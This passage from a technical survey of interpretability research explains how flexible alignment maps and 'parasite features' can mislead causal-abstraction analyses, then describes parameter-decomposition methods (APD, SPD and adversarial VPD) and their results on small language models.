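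An activation uniquely identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can decode which inputs a swap combines, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activation that makes the network output that answer. The map then does the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. On the task of choosing between two names, nonlinear maps reached almost perfect accuracy in randomly initialised Pythia models. They also worked well in trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely.

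Testing on new data reveals some of these failures. The nonlinear maps had low accuracy when the training and test sentences used different names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a map trained on limited data may not work on other data. Success on new data is still not conclusive, because the maps in the main experiments did generalise to unseen sentences.

### Parasite features

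Restricting the map to linear functions removes much, but not all, of this freedom. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can join a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

They illustrate this with a false rule of English, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one:

- The man next to the counter *is*
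- The woman next to the counter *are*

Suppose a competent model stores the subject's gender as g (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and its number as n (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The activations (g, n) for "man" and "woman" are then (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Only n affects the verb.

A linear map can use the coordinates a = g and b = n − g. For "man", a is −1 and b is 0. For "woman", a is 1 and b is −2. Replacing the a in "man" with the a from "woman" gives a = 1 and b = 0, which converts back to g = 1 and n = b + g = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives n = −3, so the verb stays singular. Every swap agrees with the false rule, although gender never affects the verb in a normal run.

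A rotation has less freedom because it can't stretch the gender difference. Swapping along the diagonal between g and n would move "man" only to (0, 0), halfway between singular and plural. A larger gender difference would move it across the boundary. Rotations can provably find parasite features, but under stricter conditions. For general linear maps, the main requirements are a direction that separates the inputs cleanly, another that controls the output, and enough separation for the swap to cross the boundary without disturbing other cases.

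In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made gender control the verb much more effectively than a rotation alone. A rule that gender determines the verb is implausible, but the same kind of map also found a more believable variable in Llama-3.1-8B, namely whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers.

For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Replacing the first sum's carry variable with the second's should change the first answer to 81. The slightly more flexible map could produce this change reliably, even on sums not used to train it, but rotations could not.

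Closer inspection suggested that the map had again joined unrelated directions. One direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular one added or subtracted ten. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which should not be possible with a real carry variable. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also controlled the verb.

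Removing the two-dimensional carry subspace reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop may be real, but it is far too small for a variable the sums depend on. The result is not conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for an ablation. Llama may also represent the carry nonlinearly, in a way this map did not capture.

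Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways as a special case of parasite features. A parasite feature is harder to detect because both of its directions may be active in normal runs, and the network may use each for something else. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, but the paper defines causal independence only informally, so deciding whether a feature is a parasite still takes judgement.

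### How much a successful swap proves

A more flexible alignment map makes a successful swap weaker evidence about the network, because the map could have created the relationship itself. It also makes a failed swap stronger evidence that the variable is absent. If swapping individual neurons fails, the variable may still lie along another direction, and if swaps fail under every rotation, it may lie on a curve.

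| Alignment map | What it can find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | Variables stored in separate neurons | Misses variables spread across neurons |
| Rotation | Variables in flat subspaces | Can use dormant pathways and, under stricter conditions, parasite features |
| General linear map | The same, with stretching between directions | Finds parasite features more easily |
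| Flexible nonlinear map | Variables stored in almost any form | Can fit almost any algorithm |

There is no agreed way to choose the right level of flexibility. The best an analyst can do is start with the simplest map that could plausibly work, then check whether the result survives controls such as these:

- Test the map on new names, facts and sentence templates. This catches maps that have memorised their training examples, but the carry experiment shows that it does not rule out parasites.
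- Train the same kind of map on a random network or one that can't do the task. High accuracy there means that the map can supply the answer without help from the network.
- Try to align the network with a rule it should not follow, such as choosing a verb by gender. If this works equally well, success with a plausible rule is weak evidence.
- Check whether the direction that separates the inputs also controls the output, and whether earlier components write to it in normal runs. Where possible, use the residual stream between layers, since information cannot bypass it.
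- Compare swapped activations with real ones. An activation that never occurs normally may trigger behaviour that has nothing to do with the task.
- Remove the subspace and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size and similar variance. A large difference is evidence that the network needs the variable, while a small one could mean that the network has a backup.

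## Splitting the weights into separable mechanisms

Swapping part of an activation tests a variable an analyst has already proposed. Causal modularity, the last of the five signatures, can also guide the search for variables. If a network's computation has separate parts, we should be able to write its weights as a sum of pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input. Parameter decomposition is the search for such a sum.

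The case for splitting the weights begins with an objection to methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation. In 2025 a group of interpretability researchers argued that these methods find features of the activations, which compactly describe the activation cloud. An analyst usually wants features of the model, which compactly describe what the network computes. These two sets of features can differ even in very small networks.

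### What the activations leave open

A dictionary will cut a curve in the data into segments even if the network ignores the curve, as with the layer that only rotates a plane. Suppose a network outputs x + y, and y equals sin x in all of its data. The network adds any two numbers, including pairs that lie off the curve, and nothing in its weights reflects the relationship. Real text contains far more relationships than a network of limited size could learn to use, so describing a model's activations completely may be harder than describing the model.

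Suppose a layer has one unit each for blue, red, square and circle, so that a blue square produces the activation (1, 0, 1, 0). In one network, later layers use colour and shape separately. In another, the next unit computes ReLU(blue + square − 1), which is 1 for a blue square and 0 for the other three coloured shapes. The four units have the same activations in both networks. As in Leask and colleagues' example, sparsity therefore favours an atom for each combination in both, even though only the second network uses a combination.

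Sparsity can also favour the opposite mistake. If a scene contained three colours and three shapes in all nine combinations, an SAE would need six active atoms to represent the colours and shapes separately, but nine to represent the combinations. It would then tend to separate colour from shape even if later layers used the combinations.

The last example is a layer of ten ReLU units that approximates x², but three units are enough to show the problem. If they compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), the next layer can output exactly x² at every whole number from 0 to 3 with the weights (1, 2, 2). At x = 3, for instance, the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The next layer uses only the projection onto (1, 2, 2), but the activations do not single out this direction. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 3, their first principal component is about (0.77, 0.59, 0.22),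 which is 37° from (1, 2, 2).

Here we can read the direction from the next layer's weights, but in a large model, a layer of 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 such functions using ten neurons each. The average neuron would then help compute 20 functions, and the output weights would mix them. An SAE atom could point roughly towards one function and look interpretable, yet still include variation that no later layer uses.

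### Replies to the objection

Some researchers replied that interventions can settle which features a model uses. This works well for the curve, because moving a point off it would not disturb the addition. It works less well for the other examples, because a direction close to a real feature will have much the same effect as the feature.

Another reply was that gradients can find the hidden direction in the squaring example. The gradient of the output with respect to the activation is always a multiple of (1, 2, 2), so PCA on the gradients recovers it. This solution is good, but it relies on the next layer's weights, which is the information the critics wanted methods to include. One critic reported that optimising such gradient-based measures for sparsity had been brittle and painful.

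Others doubted that the difference matters. They argued that if we know when a model represents red squares and red circles, we also know when it represents red, and we can add up the effects of the two. The critics answered that the same argument would defend raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but leave the analyst to work out how they combine. The argument is stronger for monitoring whether a topic is present than for explaining the computation.

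The weights of a classifier that separates A from B are not enough on their own to determine what A and B are. Parameter decomposition therefore uses data to decide how to split the weights.

### The shortest description of a network

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from minimum description length, the principle that the shortest description of the data is the best. A list of every neuron's weights describes a network perfectly, but explaining any one output would require most of that long list. If we can divide the weights into specialised components, the description of each output becomes shorter.

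Braun and colleagues aim to split a network's weights into components that are faithful, minimal and simple. The components are faithful if they add up to the network's weights, minimal if few of them are needed to reproduce the output on any one input, and simple if each spans few layers and consists of low-rank matrices.

Each component has one number for every weight in the network, so it can span neurons, attention heads and layers. If a network stores a fact across several layers, such as that the sky is blue, one component could contain all of it. Changing that component should affect the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

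Attribution-based parameter decomposition first runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network again with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. Other penalties keep the sum of the components equal to the original weights and the rank of each component low. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, one of which computed more functions than it had neurons.

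### Learning which pieces can go

The attribution-based method was impractical for larger networks. Storing 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. And gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of removing a component.

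Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁vᵀ₁ + u₂vᵀ₂ + … + u_C vᵀ_C

A subcomponent computes a single number from the activation, v·h, and outputs u multiplied by that number. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, specifying a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

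In place of k, they trained a function to predict each subcomponent's causal importance gᵢ, a number from 0 to 1, for each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ

where rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while one with an importance of 0 can stay, disappear or end up anywhere in between. One part of the loss penalises changes in the network's output, and another penalises high importance. The best strategy is therefore to give a subcomponent high importance only when removing it would do damage.

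The unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, which prevents the decomposition from becoming a lookup table. If we only had to remove them all at once, we could invent a separate subcomponent for every training input, design it to give the right output, and switch it on only for that input. These subcomponents would have no relation to the network's mechanisms. They fail the stricter requirement because the subcomponents for other inputs would interfere whenever they were left on.

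The coloured shapes show what this requirement adds. Suppose the network's output depends on everything one matrix computes from the four units, and we try to give each coloured shape its own component. The component for blue squares must contribute nothing on the other three shapes, since we have to be free to keep it or remove it there. But

(1, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 0, 1)

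or in words, blue square = red square + blue circle − red circle. A component is linear, so if it gives zero for the three shapes on the right, it also gives zero for blue squares. The split is impossible, while separate components for colours and shapes pass the test.

In the network with the unit ReLU(blue + square − 1), by contrast, the component that reads blue + square is important only for blue squares, because on the other three shapes the unit outputs zero whether or not we remove that component. The method can therefore tell apart two networks with identical activations, which no SAE trained on those activations could do.

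### Choosing the worst combination

Random masks test typical combinations, but the requirement applies to all of them. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift one output score, half by 0.01 and half by −0.01. Random masks will typically change the total by about 0.09, but removing all the negative subcomponents raises it by 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that decompositions trained only with random masks did have such weaknesses. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds an optimiser that searches for the values of rᵢ that damage the output most. The full loss is

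L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The first two terms measure the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the masked network, using adversarial and random masks. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The importance term adds up gᵢᵖ over subcomponents and tokens, where p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training so that the sum comes closer to a count of the nonzero gᵢ values. The last term keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original matrix, and any remainder counts as one more unimportant component.

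The frequency term is also new. Some subcomponents had two unrelated jobs, one when v·h was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative. If nᵢ is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch, the new term adds up

nᵢ log₂(1 + nᵢ)

Suppose two jobs each come up on a different 100 tokens. One subcomponent that does both has a penalty of 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530, but two separate ones have a combined penalty of 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332. The importance term is 200 either way, so it doesn't favor separating them. The logarithm comes partly from a description-length argument. Rounding errors in a frequently used subcomponent spoil more predictions, so we need more bits to specify it.

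Requiring complete resistance to the adversary would be too strict. In the example with 1,000 tiny effects, we would probably still want to call the subcomponents unimportant, because only a very particular choice of masks produces the large change. When testing a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, so it cannot exploit coincidences in one text. They do not know how much resistance a decomposition needs.

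### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, and left out the embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use. An average token needed 205 of them.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column compares each version with earlier stages of the original model's training.

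| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones in full, others scaled randomly | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore perform much worse than the original model. Partly restoring the omitted subcomponents, which are supposedly unimportant, reduces the loss from 2.94 to 2.84. If they made no difference, the last two rows would show the same loss.

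The adversarial tests are harsher, and the decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8.

Even so, the adversary exposed misleading explanations that simpler tests missed. The researchers searched for the subcomponents that predict the closing bracket after "< u , v". Without an adversary, the search returned just 14. These predicted the bracket correctly with all the others switched off, but failed completely when the adversary could switch others back on. The search returned a much larger circuit when it included an adversary.

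Removing the second-layer attention subcomponents that this circuit uses to write its output reduced the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015 in the original model. In the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 with everything outside the circuit switched off. Switching off the rest of a network can therefore hide the original model's dependence on certain subcomponents.

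The attention results also show that a mechanism can be important on most tokens. Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and one pair of subcomponents accounts for much of this behaviour across heads. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens. The pair's query subcomponent was the only one tested whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Ranking directions by kurtosis or sparsity would probably miss a mechanism like this.

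### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses a sparse code to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. The researchers replaced all four of the model's MLPs with transcoders and compared the result with VPD. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or active parameters.

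Some of that advantage came from the training objective. Transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output, whereas VPD learns to match the model's final predictions. The researchers therefore trained additional transcoders to match the final predictions. Some received the original model's activations at every layer, and others received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

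| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained under but did very poorly under the other conditions. They had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each MLP computes. This is decent evidence that VPD stays closer to the original computation. However, VPD's training masks different sets of matrices at random, so it covers situations similar to both tests. Transcoders trained on a mixture of both conditions would be a fairer comparison.

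VPD had no clear advantage in interpretability. To test this, a language model tried to spot the one text in a group that did not activate a given subcomponent or feature. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than features from transcoders trained on final predictions.

### Splitting and agreement between runs

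Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether feature splitting also affects VPD by training it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the measure used in this test, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. However, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

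In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had an output direction that matched more than one feature in the large one, counting a cosine above 0.5 as a match. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%. But a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, so this comparison is weaker than it looks, and the stable number of subcomponents is better evidence.

Few items matched even between runs of the same size. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each item and its closest counterpart in a run with a different seed.

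| Items compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD read directions (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions (u) | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

All the VPD scores are well above those for untrained subcomponents, which were 0.13 for each of the read and write directions and 0.01 for the whole subcomponent. The whole-subcomponent score is naturally lower than the other two because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their read and write directions. Even allowing for this, ordinary transcoders are much more reproducible than VPD subcomponents.

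Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the low agreement between runs matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness is more important than agreement. They may be right, but the low agreement makes it hard to call any particular subcomponent the network's own mechanism. It would help to test whether the subcomponents important on a given input span similar subspaces in different runs. If they do, the runs may have found the same mechanisms and divided them differently.

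### Editing a mechanism by hand

A good description of a mechanism should let us change it predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model predict "o" after the opening colon or semicolon of an emoticon, so that every emoticon would become a surprised face. Colons and semicolons have many other uses, so changing the model's response to all of them would not work.

They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active mainly at the start of emoticons. They picked one and replaced its write direction with the direction that promotes "o":

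W_new = W − uvᵀ − αovᵀ

Here o is a unit vector and α sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because v·h is negative when this subcomponent is active, so the edit adds a positive amount of o. The edit increased the probability of "o" in emoticons and had limited effects elsewhere.

For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), a standard way of fine-tuning a model by adding a small matrix to its weights. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, and the adapters also benefited from the decomposition, which supplied their training examples. The edit shows that at least one subcomponent does roughly what its label suggests, but not that editing by hand is better than training.

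### From pieces to whole mechanisms

A rank-one piece of one matrix is often only part of a mechanism. VPD can group subcomponents afterwards by minimising another description length,

s₁(log₂ k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂ k + αr₂) + … + s_k(log₂ k + αr_k)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and rᵢ is its total rank. The first part of each term is the cost of naming the group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. This α is separate from the one in the edit.

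With 10,000 groups, naming one takes about 13.3 bits. If two subcomponents are always important on the same 100 tokens, merging them saves about 1,330 bits, because we name one group instead of two on each token. If each is important on 100 tokens but never on the same ones, merging them leaves the number of names unchanged and adds 200α bits, because we have to describe both whenever either is important.

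The method currently compares importance only at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism in which attention connects a query at one token to a key at another. The researchers did not tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it, because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable.

All these formulas measure the length of a list of weights, which may not reflect how hard it is to understand what the weights compute. Two mechanisms with short lists can interact in complicated ways when their outputs pass through the same nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues regard rank and frequency as stand-ins for computational simplicity and have no general measure of it.

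### What remains unproved

VPD has no uniqueness theorem comparable to Comon's theorem for ICA, and its criteria can select the wrong variables. Suppose a network stores colour as 1 or −1 on one axis and shape as 1 or −1 on another, and a matrix passes the two numbers to separate outputs. We could split the matrix into a colour component and a shape component, both of which matter on every input, or into components along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Every input lies on one diagonal and has no projection onto the other, so we can safely remove the other diagonal's component. The diagonal components pass every removal test and only one is needed per input, so VPD would select them, even though the outputs keep colour and shape separate.

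The size of the network that predicts causal importance is another problem. Judging by the published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This takes a lot of compute, and a powerful predictor could choose masks that produce the right answer without identifying the model's mechanisms, a risk similar to the one with flexible alignment maps. Bushnaq and colleagues say they rely more on the adversarial test because it is easy to get almost perfect reconstruction from the important subcomponents alone by training for it directly.

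Nobody has shown that large models divide into mechanisms of this kind. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its primary focus from full decomposition to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Cammarata argues instead that a network's own neurons and circuits are already its legible building blocks, so no second model is needed to extract them. If so, the MLPs of large models may have separable parts that analysts can study directly. Attention is harder to reconcile with this view, because the small model's mechanism for recent tokens was spread across several heads.
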